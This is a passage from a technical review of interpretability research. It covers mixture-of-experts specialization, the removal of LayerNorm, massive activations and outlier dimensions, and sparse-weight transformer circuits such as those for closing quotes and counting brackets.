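The right-hand side is the second half of an MLP whose hidden layer contains every expert's neurons, each scaled by its expert's weight. With eight experts of 2,048 neurons each and k = 2, the equivalent MLP has 16,384 neurons, and at least 12,288 of them are exactly zero on any token. The layer computes only the other 4,096, plus eight router scores.

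Running only some of the experts on each input should reduce the pressure to share neurons, because the layer does no computation for the experts it skips. Neurons in experts that never run together also can't interfere with each other.

But a mixture switches neurons off only in blocks. Whenever an expert runs, the layer computes all of that expert's neurons, so there is still a reason for features to share neurons within it. Bricken and colleagues also showed that neurons can have several meanings even if their features never overlap.

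### When toy experts specialize

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) adapted the toy networks from *Toy Models of Superposition*. They compressed 100 equally important features into 20 dimensions, either in one dense network or divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network stored more features than it had dimensions, while the mixtures stored roughly one per dimension. Superposition decreased as the number of experts grew.

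The dense network had lower loss at every level of feature sparsity, though the gap narrowed with more experts. So the mixtures had less superposition partly because they represented fewer features. They also used only a fifth or a quarter of their dimensions on each input, so the dense network did more computation.

Experts didn't reliably specialize. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 mixtures of ten experts each from ordinary random starting weights, and 461 of the 1,000 experts didn't represent any feature without interference. That number fell to 335 when the router initially assigned each expert its own set of features.

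In smaller mixtures with features of unequal importance, an expert specialized in a feature, representing it in its own direction, only if the router had sent it that feature from the start and the feature was among the most important it received. When all features were equally important, every expert kept its features in superposition.

### Monet's 262,144 experts

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, tried to make experts specialize by giving each layer 262,144 of them. Storing so many separate experts would take too much memory, so they built each one from two parts. A layer has 512 first matrices U_i and 512 second matrices V_j, and expert (i, j) computes

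V_j · σ(U_i x + b_i) + c_j

where b_i and c_j are learned offsets. The 512 × 512 pairs make 262,144 experts. One router weights the first matrices, another weights the second, and an expert's weight is the product of the two. In a second version, which performed better, each expert takes half of its neurons from each of two sets.

These experts are much less independent than their number suggests. In the first version, ignoring the offsets and the use of several routers in parallel, the sum over all pairs factorizes:

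Σ_i Σ_j g_i h_j V_j σ(U_i x) = (Σ_j h_j V_j) · (Σ_i g_i σ(U_i x))

The layer therefore blends the outputs of the first matrices, then applies a blend of the second matrices. Expert (32, 49) has no weights of its own and shares its neurons with 511 other experts.

Monet scored slightly but consistently lower than ordinary networks that were a little smaller and trained on the same amount of data. At three sizes, its better version averaged 45.3%, 47.8% and 51.1% on eight benchmarks, compared with 46.3%, 48.4% and 52.0% for the ordinary networks. With five worked examples in the prompt, the gap at the largest size was 1.7 points. Monet's implementation computes all the parts for every token and multiplies the unselected ones by zero, so it doesn't save computation in the usual way.

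The main evidence for specialization comes from deleting experts. For each of 14 subjects, Park and colleagues deleted the experts whose routing probability was at least twice as high for that subject as for any other, then tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Deleting a subject's own experts lowered accuracy by 5.5 points in chemistry but only 0.8 in law, and the largest side effect on another subject was 2.4 points. In an ordinary network, suppressing the history neurons lowered biology accuracy by 8.0 points. Some of the extra damage may be because the researchers suppressed about 6% of the ordinary network's neurons per subject but only 2.2% of Monet's experts.

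The results were clearer for programming languages. In a version of Monet trained on code, deleting the Python experts reduced the share of Python problems that the model solved within 100 attempts by 30.6 points. Deleting the JavaScript experts reduced the share for JavaScript by 9.1 points. Scores in the other languages fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points on average.

To reduce toxic output, Park and colleagues deleted the experts whose routing scores correlated with it. On prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, deleting 4.1% of the experts lowered the probability of a toxic response from 93% to 77% without reducing the benchmark average. Deleting 14.4% lowered the probability to 56% and reduced the benchmark average by about one point.

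These tests show that some groups of experts are specific to a subject or language, but not that each expert has one meaning. One published example suggests otherwise. Park and colleagues present expert 48,936 as responding to "Bay" in the geographical sense, as in "Bay Area", but seven of its ten strongest activations are on "Water", mostly in the names of water utilities.

### MoE-X and the sparsest expert

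Yang and colleagues kept the number of experts small and made each one sparse. Their design, MoE-X, modifies an ordinary mixture by using ReLU in the experts, so that many neurons output exactly zero, and by steering the router toward experts that are likely to have few active neurons.

Computing every expert to count its active neurons would defeat the purpose, so the router estimates the number. It treats the weights that connect each input coordinate to an expert's neurons as draws from a Gaussian distribution. A neuron's value before ReLU is then also Gaussian, with a mean μ and standard deviation s that are cheap to compute from x. The expected number of active neurons among D is

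D · Φ(μ/s)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. For an expert with 2,048 neurons, μ/s = −1 predicts 325 active neurons and μ/s = −2 predicts 47, so the router prefers the second case. The resulting scores correlated strongly with the experts' actual sparsity.

Yang and colleagues trained networks on chess games and measured interpretability in two ways. Coverage finds the best single neuron for detecting each property of the board, such as a knight on f3, and averages their F1 scores. (The F1 score combines how many of a detector's alarms are correct with how many true cases it catches.) Reconstruction measures how well the neurons' activations reveal the board position. All the networks used the same number of parameters per token:

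| Network | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GeLU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, first version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

SoLU and Monet, both designed for interpretability, did worse than the ordinary dense network. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet did badly because its experts share parts and so can't function independently.

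An ordinary mixture already had almost the same coverage as MoE-X. Adding ReLU alone raised reconstruction to 0.829, so the new router contributed only about 0.01 to each score. Coverage also favours mixtures, because it counts only the best neuron for each property and mixtures have four times as many neurons. In the same researchers' preliminary chess experiments, a dense network with 8,192 neurons reached a coverage of 0.53. This suggests that width matters more than routing, although that network computed twice as many neurons per token as MoE-X and its training may have differed in other ways.

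On a collection of web pages, the small MoE-X had a perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) of 19.4, which was worse than an ordinary mixture's 18.4 but better than GPT-2 Small's 22.8. The medium MoE-X did slightly better than the ordinary mixture, with 14.8 against 15.4. The mixtures had an advantage over GPT-2 because they used about 50% more parameters per token.

The small MoE-X had auto-interpretation scores similar to those of sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 Small, and the medium one scored higher. The test sampled equally from each tenth of the activation range, so it avoided the bias towards strong activations that affected the SoLU ratings.

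### Experts with a single neuron

Experts can be as small as one neuron. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, introduced a layer called sgatlin in which each expert is a single neuron without an activation function. It computes

y = Σ g_i · w_i^out · (w_i^in · x)

over the eight neurons with the highest router scores g_i. The vector w_i^in determines what neuron i reads from the residual stream, and w_i^out determines what it writes. The full layer adds up several such sums.

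Scoring every neuron separately would take a lot of computation, so the router computes two short lists of scores and combines them in pairs. Two lists of 1,024 scores are enough to rank about a million neurons. In the largest models, fewer than 0.1% of the layer's parameters are active on a token.

Once the router has set the weights g_i for a token, the rest of the layer is linear, so a single matrix describes its effect on that token. The layer as a whole is still nonlinear, because the router selects different neurons for different inputs and gives them different weights.

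Schug compared sgatlin with two dense layers and two mixtures, training models with up to 4 billion parameters at four fixed compute budgets. Sgatlin was competitive at every budget. Surprisingly, adding an activation function made it worse. At the largest budget, this raised perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1. Schug measured compute in arithmetic operations and warns that the results may not translate into shorter training times on hardware built for dense layers.

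The interpretability study used a four-layer model trained on children's stories. Schug treated the set of router weights at each token as a circuit and looked for tokens with similar circuits. The closest matches for the name "Max" included other names, and those for "dog" included other animals. For "wore", even the closest matches were distant and had no obvious connection to it.

Schug then gave the model prompts such as "The turtle was" and replaced the router weights with those from a prompt about a different noun. This shifted the prediction towards the other noun's adjective, but only moderately. Replacing the weights at the noun had a stronger effect than replacing them at the last word, which suggests that the model retrieves the association when it reads the noun. Schug didn't do a matching analysis of an ordinary network, where names might cluster too, so the study doesn't show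 that sgatlin is more interpretable.

Even a single-neuron expert can have several meanings. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) call such experts "monosemantic by construction" because each reads one direction and writes one direction. But after inspecting the words that 8,192 experts promoted, they judged only about 15% of the experts to be clear specialists and 65% to be moderately polysemantic. Blocking one expert for words about time reduced the probability of such words by 34% on relevant prompts. Blocking the experts they had identified for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely chose them.

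### What ordinary mixtures learn

If mixtures trained only for efficiency became interpretable anyway, special designs would matter less. Researchers disagree about whether this happens, partly because they test different claims:

- A neuron has one meaning among the tokens that its expert processes.
- A whole expert has one meaning, so one description covers everything it does.
- A path has one meaning, where a path is the sequence of experts that a token visits in successive layers.

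None of these implies the others. An expert that covers several topics could contain one neuron that responds only to chess openings and another that responds only to tax law. Similarly, if one expert handles names and numbers, and an expert in the next layer handles names and verbs, only names are routed through both. That path has a single meaning even though neither expert does.

### Neurons inside ordinary experts

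In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested neurons in 12 dense and mixture models. For each of 58 properties, such as parts of speech and LaTeX syntax, they trained a classifier that could use only a few neurons. Classifiers that used a single neuron were often almost perfect in mixtures and much worse in dense models. Mixtures that ran a smaller fraction of their experts had a larger advantage. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, beat a dense model of the same family with 7 billion, so total size doesn't explain the difference.

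The method makes mixtures look better in other ways, though. The researchers tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, and reported the best expert in the best layer. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers of 128 experts, the reported expert is the best of 6,144 candidates, while a dense model has only one candidate per layer. The filtering can also leave an expert with mostly positive examples. If 90% of its tokens have the property, a classifier that always predicts "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.95.

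These neurons may therefore be informative only after the router has narrowed down the input. A neuron that detects one property well may also respond to others.

### Whole experts

Herbst and colleagues also asked a language model to describe whole experts from the 20 passages on which each had its largest outputs. Another language model used the descriptions to recognise new passages, with an F1 score above 0.8 for most experts. One expert promoted closing brackets in LaTeX, and another promoted terms from patents. The researchers conclude that experts perform narrow tasks rather than cover broad subjects. This could explain why Park and colleagues found no expert in OLMoE that met their criterion for specializing in an exam subject.

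To check the descriptions, Herbst and colleagues wrote sentences in which a given expert should promote a particular word. The expert was usually among the eight largest contributors to that word in its layer, and the router did not select it on 80% of control sentences. Both results are weaker than they sound, because OLMoE runs only 8 of its 64 experts per token. Any expert the router selects is therefore in the top eight, and a randomly picked expert would be inactive 87.5% of the time. The cases in which the expert was the largest contributor are better evidence for the descriptions.

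Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, used a sparse autoencoder instead. They trained it on the output of one mixture layer at a time in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Before its activation function, a sparse autoencoder feature is a dot product with the layer's output plus an offset. Since that output is a weighted sum, the feature's value splits exactly into contributions from the experts:

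a · y + b = Σ ω_j (a · f_j(x)) + b

At layer 30, the largest contributor supplied 51% of the total positive contribution on average, although the highest router weight averaged only 23%. In each of the three layers tested, 85–93% of features had one or two experts that supplied at least a fifth of their activation on average.

Although most features depend mainly on one or two experts, an expert at layer 30 was a main contributor to 9,170 features on average. An expert's features often had a common theme. For one expert, 86.7% of sampled features concerned Java, compared with 1.9% of features sampled from other experts. Others concentrated on front-end web code or geometry, but expert 72 combined algorithms with exercise and health.

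Many experts therefore have a recognizable theme, but some have two, and a theme is much looser than a single meaning. Zhuo and colleagues studied only one model and acknowledge that errors in the autoencoder carry over to their results. They leave for future work whether removing an expert mainly affects the features attributed to it.

### Paths through several layers

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, argue that single experts are the wrong unit of analysis. They traced 500 colon tokens through Qwen3-30B-A3B and found that colons in Python type annotations, in times of day, and before lists or explanations took visibly different paths through the experts. They then grouped tokens in another model, GPT-OSS-20B, by the highest-scoring expert at each of nine consecutive layers. One group contained the English word "overseas" and two Chinese words with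 the same meaning.

A path should have a narrower meaning than an expert simply because it contains more information. With 32 experts per layer, nine layers allow about 35 trillion paths, far more than the roughly 10 million tokens the researchers had. Even coarse categories can pick out very similar tokens when nine of them are combined.

Ye and colleagues have a better argument. They split the residual stream into the part that affects the router's scores and the part perpendicular to it, then clustered tokens by each part across the same nine layers. Nearly all the clusters from both parts were interpretable. But ten tokens sampled from a cluster included an average of 4.3 distinct tokens when the clusters were based on the part that affects the router, and only 1.1 when they were based on the other part. The first part therefore seems to group words by function, while the second mostly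 identifies the word itself.

This is evidence that paths carry meaning, but not that they are good units for explaining a computation. Someone would still have to work out what each expert does to the tokens on a path, and the analysis considers only the highest-scoring expert at each layer. Ye and colleagues suggest steering experts by changing the part that the router reads, but leave open whether that part's separation from the rest carries over to the model's behaviour.

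## Normalization layers and outlier dimensions

Besides finding out what neurons and experts represent, researchers have to separate the effect of one part of the network from the effects of the others. Normalization layers make this difficult. Nearly all large language models normalize the residual stream before every attention layer, every MLP layer and the unembedding, because this stabilizes training. (The extra LayerNorm in SoLU networks sits inside the MLP layer and causes a different problem.)

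### How one part changes the effect of another

The two common versions are

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/r

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of x, and r is their root mean square. The vectors γ and β are learned, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Subtracting the mean, multiplying by γ and adding β are harmless because one can merge them into the neighbouring weight matrices. Dividing by σ or r is a problem because both depend on everything in the stream and differ from token to token.

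Suppose an attention head writes (1, 0, 0, 0) to a stream with four coordinates, and the score for "cat" is 10 times the first coordinate after RMSNorm (with γ = 1):

| Rest of the stream | Full stream | r | Score for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10, 10, 10) | (1, 10, 10, 10) | 8.67 | 1.15 |
| (0, 5, 5, 5) | (1, 5, 5, 5) | 4.36 | 2.29 |

Halving the rest of the stream doubles the effect of the head's contribution. If a second head wrote half of the rest, (0, 5, 5, 5), removing that head would double the score for "cat", even though it writes nothing to the coordinate that determines the score. In this way, almost every part of a transformer affects almost every later part.

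Researchers usually work around this by freezing the scale, or treating σ or r as a constant. They can then multiply a head's output by the unembedding to estimate its direct effect on each token's score, a method called direct logit attribution. In the example, this method would wrongly assign the second head zero effect on "cat".

### Removing LayerNorm from trained networks

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, made the frozen scale part of the network. He replaced σ in GPT-2 Small with its average over a few prompts, so that each LayerNorm became a linear function. Doing this everywhere at once broke the model irreparably. He therefore removed the layers one at a time while continuing to train the model:

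1. Remove the LayerNorms before the MLP layers.
2. Remove those that feed the queries and keys of the attention layers.
3. Remove those that feed the values, which were more sensitive.
4. Remove the last one, before the unembedding.
5. Phase out a separate constant for the first token and for tokens that mark the end of a text, where σ is much larger.

This took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one processor. The best model had a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for an ordinary GPT-2 Small fine-tuned on the same schedule. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimates that a 0.05 increase in loss is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million. He doesn't expect companies to accept such an increase, but thinks understanding any capable language model would be a major success.

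Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the procedure to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. An early version that worked for the smallest model failed on larger ones, so they added a penalty that pushes σ towards the same value at every token position. The table shows how much higher the loss was than in an ordinary copy fine-tuned for equally long:

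| Model | Web text | The Pile, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.067 | 0.065 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.025 | 0.063 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.025 | 0.017 |

Fine-tuning for longer did not close the gap. The filter removed sequences with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data. Without this filter, the largest model, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm, had an average loss of 130 on the Pile, although its median loss was close to normal. A very small number of sequences raised the average, presumably because nothing limits the scores when an unusual input produces a very large vector.

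A gentler method multiplies the normalization by a gate that slowly closes during training. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) reports that a version that keeps the final LayerNorm has losses in the same range as those of Baroni and colleagues. But that LayerNorm makes direct logit attribution inexact, so this version would mostly help with tracing connections inside the network.

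### Which analyses improved

Baroni and colleagues report that direct logit attribution misjudged the effects of attention heads in the original GPT-2 Small by 49% of their average size. The error was necessarily zero in the model without LayerNorm, because the estimate and the true direct effect are the same formula once the last step is linear. The 49% is more informative because it measures how far off the usual approximation can be.

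Attribution patching estimates the effect of swapping in an activation from another prompt. It does this by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient. Researchers had blamed LayerNorm for much of the method's error, but removing LayerNorm did not improve the estimates on 480 prompts about who gave something to whom, so other nonlinear steps are probably responsible.

Removing LayerNorm also changed what the model does. GPT-2 has "confidence neurons" in its last MLP layer, which have large weights but affect the scores of all tokens about equally. They change σ, which makes all the scores larger or smaller and the prediction more or less certain. Ablating the three main ones in GPT-2 Medium raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the one without LayerNorm, which was also overconfident. Heimersheim took the success of his procedure as evidence that freezing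 the scale probably doesn't hide important behaviour. These neurons are a counterexample, and a reason to check any finding from the modified models against the originals. Baroni and colleagues leave open whether circuits get smaller without LayerNorm.

### Replacements trained from scratch

A designer could also avoid normalization from the start. Small models can train without it, but Baroni and colleagues doubt that this would work for large ones. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replace each normalization layer with Dynamic Tanh (DyT):

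DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β

Tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, and α is learned. Networks with DyT performed as well as normalized ones or better. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports even better results on images, speech and DNA with a similar S-shaped function, erf(αx + s).

DyT acts on each coordinate separately, so the second head in the "cat" example could no longer change the score by writing to other coordinates. DyT therefore also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, which RMSNorm does not do once γ is merged into the next matrix. Contributions to the same coordinate still interact under DyT. At α = 0.5, adding 1 to a coordinate raises tanh(αx) by 0.46 if the coordinate was 0, and by 0.02 if it was 4. One also cannot merge DyT into the neighbouring matrices.

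The case for both functions is based on performance. *SCALAR* (2025) studies how sparsely the features of sparse autoencoders interact in toy language models, and discusses DyT in an appendix. But there seems to be no evidence that larger networks trained with DyT are easier to reverse-engineer.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

Some numbers in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2024) defines a massive activation as a value that exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 values in a layer met the definition, always in the same two coordinates and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

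Outlier dimensions are coordinates that are large at many tokens. They are milder and more widespread than massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B, and none were the coordinates with massive activations.

Massive activations barely depend on the input text. Setting the four massive activations to zero made the model useless, but setting them to their averages left its perplexity at 5.47. The network therefore uses them as constants. A researcher who used only zero ablation would wrongly conclude that they carry crucial information about the input.

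Their main use seems to involve attention. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head that has nothing relevant to read still has to put its weight somewhere. Many heads put it on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how normalization helps:

1. One or two early layers, usually MLP layers, write the huge values at a few tokens.
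2. The values stay in the residual stream because later layers only add to it.
3. Normalization divides by the size of the vector, which the huge values dominate. With values of 2,600 and 1,500 among 4,096 coordinates, r is about 47, and an ordinary 0.2 shrinks to 0.004.
4. The token now looks almost the same to every layer, whatever the text, so heads can reliably find it.
5. Layers near the end write the opposite values and cancel the spike.

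*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the first MLP layer's output at the first token eliminated the sinks in LLaMA3 8B. But other networks can have sinks without the spikes. In the GPT-2 models without LayerNorm, the first token's vector was no longer unusually long, yet the share of heads that gave it at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55% to 45%. Sun, Canziani and colleagues were able to suppress the spikes and the sinks separately without making the model worse at predicting text.

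### How large values mislead the tools

Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, and researchers often use it to judge whether two tokens have similar meanings. Suppose two tokens have perpendicular vectors of length 10, so their similarity is 0. If both also have a value of 30 in one additional coordinate, their similarity rises to 900/1,000 = 0.9, even though their other coordinates haven't changed. Timkey and van Schijndel found in 2021 that a few such "rogue dimensions" dominate the similarity between tokens in language models.

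Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that massive activations put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along a single direction in the middle layers of ten language models. An autoencoder that reproduces this direction gets a high explained-variance score even if it misses much of the rest. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside that direction.

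The autoencoder can also build the dominant direction from many different combinations of features. For example, (1, 0) is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). Removing either half changes the vector's direction, so each feature looks important even though the choice of pair was arbitrary. In five of the models, about 44 to 48 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in an autoencoder trained from a different random initialization, whereas only 19 to 27 would be expected among 50 features picked at random.

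Delisle and Tan remedy this by subtracting the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recur, from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. If the autoencoder is already trained, excluding features aligned with that direction from the ranking works about as well. Neither remedy makes autoencoders reliable in general, since only 44–68% of all features recur even with the direction removed.

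Probes seem less affected, perhaps because a trained classifier can learn to give little weight to an uninformative direction. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on 20 autoencoder features for four text-sorting tasks, and removing the dominant direction changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model.

### Why particular coordinates become special

In theory, the residual stream has no privileged basis, so large features should be spread over many coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated why this prediction fails in a model with 200 million parameters. They measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above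 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

Three experiments tested possible causes of the outliers. In the first, a version of LayerNorm that treats all rotations of the coordinates alike left the outliers at least as extreme, which rules out LayerNorm's slight preference for the ordinary coordinates as the cause. In the second, rotating a finished model's weights barely changed its loss, so rounding errors during normal use weren't the cause. The third trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. The model performed just as well, and the outliers disappeared from the stream but returned in the coordinates that the layers used for their own computation.

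This points to the optimizer, Adam, which divides the update for each weight by the typical size of that weight's gradient. For a gradient of (3, 1), its first step goes in the direction (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the first axis lies along the gradient, the step follows the gradient exactly. Plain gradient descent takes the same step in either coordinate system. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah did not test this explanation by training a model without Adam. A follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, compared Adam with gradient descent. According to Caples, one of its authors, gradient descent treats all directions the same, so features are very unlikely to line up with the coordinates by chance.

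*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) also finds that large learning rates adapted to each coordinate are crucial for outliers, but adds that normalization promotes outliers. This is compatible with the findings of Elhage and colleagues, who changed the type of normalization but never removed it.

### Training without outliers

Researchers mostly try to prevent outliers to save memory. An activation stored in 4 bits can take only 16 values, and if one of them has to represent an outlier, the ordinary activations all round to nearly the same number.

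In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced Adam with Muon, an optimizer that doesn't rescale each coordinate separately; gave each RMSNorm a single learned scale instead of one per coordinate; and added a learned matrix after the embedding to spread out large values. Excess kurtosis fell from 1,818.56 to 0.04, and training took 2% longer. When quantized to 4 bits, the model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam.

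In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply each attention head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, computed from the current token, so a head can output almost nothing without needing an attention sink. In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average of each layer's largest activation fell from 1,053 to 94. Perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76, a bigger improvement than they got from adding extra heads or experts with at least as many parameters. The gate slowed the model by less than 2%. Developers have a reason to add the gate even if they don't care about interpretability, whereas they have no such reason to remove LayerNorm.

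It is less clear whether such training helps with analysis, and low kurtosis isn't enough to show that it does. *QuaRot* (2024) removes outlier coordinates from a finished model by rotating its activations, without changing the output. A spike of 2,600 in one of 4,096 coordinates can become about 41 in every coordinate. But rotation leaves all lengths and angles unchanged, so one direction would still dominate cosine similarities and the autoencoder's score. A training method can only help with these problems if it shrinks the activations along that direction. Gated attention probably does, since it reduces the largest activations by a factor of about eleven without rotating anything.

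The closest direct test comes from image models. Delisle and Tan compared versions of DINOv2, a vision transformer, with and without registers, which are extra tokens that can hold the network's large values. Registers cut the dominant direction's share of the variance at the image positions from 96% to about 4%. This nearly eliminated the difference between the autoencoder's overall score and its score on the other directions. Adding registers after training had the same effect as including them during training, so even here the benefit did not require training the network differently.

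## Sparse weights and small circuits

Even without normalization layers, an ordinary transformer is hard to trace because each neuron has so many connections. If the residual stream is 2,048 numbers long, every MLP neuron reads from and writes to all of them. Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most of these connections are removed by setting their weights to exactly zero. They aimed for each neuron to have only a few dozen connections, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

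The limit on nonzero weights discourages spreading a feature across many coordinates. Writing a feature to 50 coordinates of the residual stream takes 50 nonzero weights, and each neuron that reads all of it needs 50 more. A feature with its own coordinate takes one weight to write and one more for each neuron that reads it. The limit also gives the residual stream a privileged basis. If a neuron reads two coordinates with weights (1, 0), rotating the stream by 45 degrees turns the weights into (0.71, 0.71), so the same computation needs two connections instead of one.

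### Training with few nonzero weights

The networks resemble GPT-2 and learn from Python code that earlier OpenAI models had written. Each training step has two parts:

1. Update every weight, including those that are currently zero, with AdamW, a variant of Adam.
2. In each matrix, keep the weights with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.

A weight set to zero can therefore become nonzero again if an update makes it larger than one of the weights that were kept. The fraction of weights kept starts at 100% and usually falls steadily over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest networks. The learning rate has to rise as the number of nonzero weights falls. Without this adjustment, Gao and colleagues got no benefit from the gradual schedule.

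They also imposed mild activation sparsity by keeping only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in the network. Some activation sparsity led to smaller circuits at a given loss, but too much made the results worse.

One part of the network stays dense, a table that adds a learned score for every possible next token based only on the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but each has an obvious meaning. With this table, the sparse weights don't have to store how often one token follows another.

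### Finding the circuit

For each of their 20 Python tasks, Gao and colleagues search for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 by giving every node an on/off switch. Each switch is on if its learned number is positive. A tiny change in that number almost never flips the switch, so the gradient is almost always zero and gradient descent can't adjust the number. The algorithm therefore computes gradients as if the switch were a smooth S-shaped curve.

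The switches have the same settings for every prompt and token, so a circuit has to work for the whole task. By contrast, the "eat" circuit that Korznikov and colleagues found in their Sparse Transformer had to explain only one prediction.

After training the switches, Gao and colleagues search for the number of nodes at which the circuit exactly reaches the target loss. They also rescale and shift the circuit's final scores, because pruned networks are often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this correction is principled in general.

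### How circuit size depends on width and sparsity

The 16-fold difference in circuit size between a sparse and a dense network of equal ability was roughly the same for stricter and looser target losses. Ablating only the circuits severely damaged performance.

Making weights sparser produces smaller circuits but raises the loss. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed reduced both circuit size and loss. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of possible connections and halves the average number of nonzero weights per neuron. The wider network can still represent everything the narrower one could, and it allows more arrangements of the same number of connections.

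Sparser networks are not better on every measure. Gao and colleagues tested whether the exact strength of each activation matters by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of two values. If the circuit still works, researchers only have to explain when each node is high or low. The results were noisy, but networks with more nonzero weights generally did better.

Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping sparse networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their 2026 survey. Sparse networks also need 100–1,000 times as much compute as dense ones of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues experimented with linking sparse networks to existing dense ones. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead approximates a trained network's weight matrices by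 products of sparse ones.

Interesting behaviour may also need much larger circuits. When Gao and colleagues announced the work on the AI Alignment Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like the goals and principles behind important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that complex behaviour would produce extremely large circuits, which people might need automated tools to understand. Capable models may even do some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

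### Closing a string

The smallest circuit that Gao and colleagues explain in full decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. The opening bracket and quote form one token, either (" or ('. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in four steps:

1. The embedding marks double quotes in one coordinate of the residual stream and single quotes in another.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine these coordinates. One is positive for both kinds of quote, so it detects where a string opens. The other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
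3. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 looks for the opening quote. Its query is a positive constant, and its key comes from the neuron that detects quotes.
4. The head's value comes from the neuron that distinguishes the two kinds. The head copies this value to the last position, where it raises the score of the matching closing quote.

To see why the text in between has little effect on the head's output, suppose the dot product of query and key is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at each of the 19 other tokens. The quote then gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 19), or 89%, of the attention. If the value is 1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 for the other tokens, the head outputs 0.89 or −0.89.

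The circuit accounts for the task but not for everything its parts do. It uses only nine of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's channels to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also checked what the nodes respond to in ordinary code and found that only some have exactly one meaning.

### Counting brackets

Another circuit decides whether to end a row of a list with one closing bracket or, if the list is nested, with two:

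1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three coordinates of the residual stream.
2. A head in layer 2 adds these coordinates together. Its queries are almost zero, so it attends to all tokens equally and outputs an average. The more of the text consists of opening brackets, the stronger this signal.
3. A head in layer 4 turns the signal into a yes-or-no answer. It has an attention sink, in this case a learned constant that competes with the tokens for attention. When the signal is weak, the sink takes almost all the attention and the head outputs almost nothing. When the signal is strong, the tokens win, and the head raises the score of the double bracket.

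In the last step, the tokens get 2% of the attention if their combined score is 4 below the sink's and 98% if it is 4 above, so a small change in the signal can switch the answer.

Because the second step takes an average, Gao and colleagues could predict the network's errors on very long lists and on lists that follow unmatched brackets. The very long lists also caused errors in dense networks.

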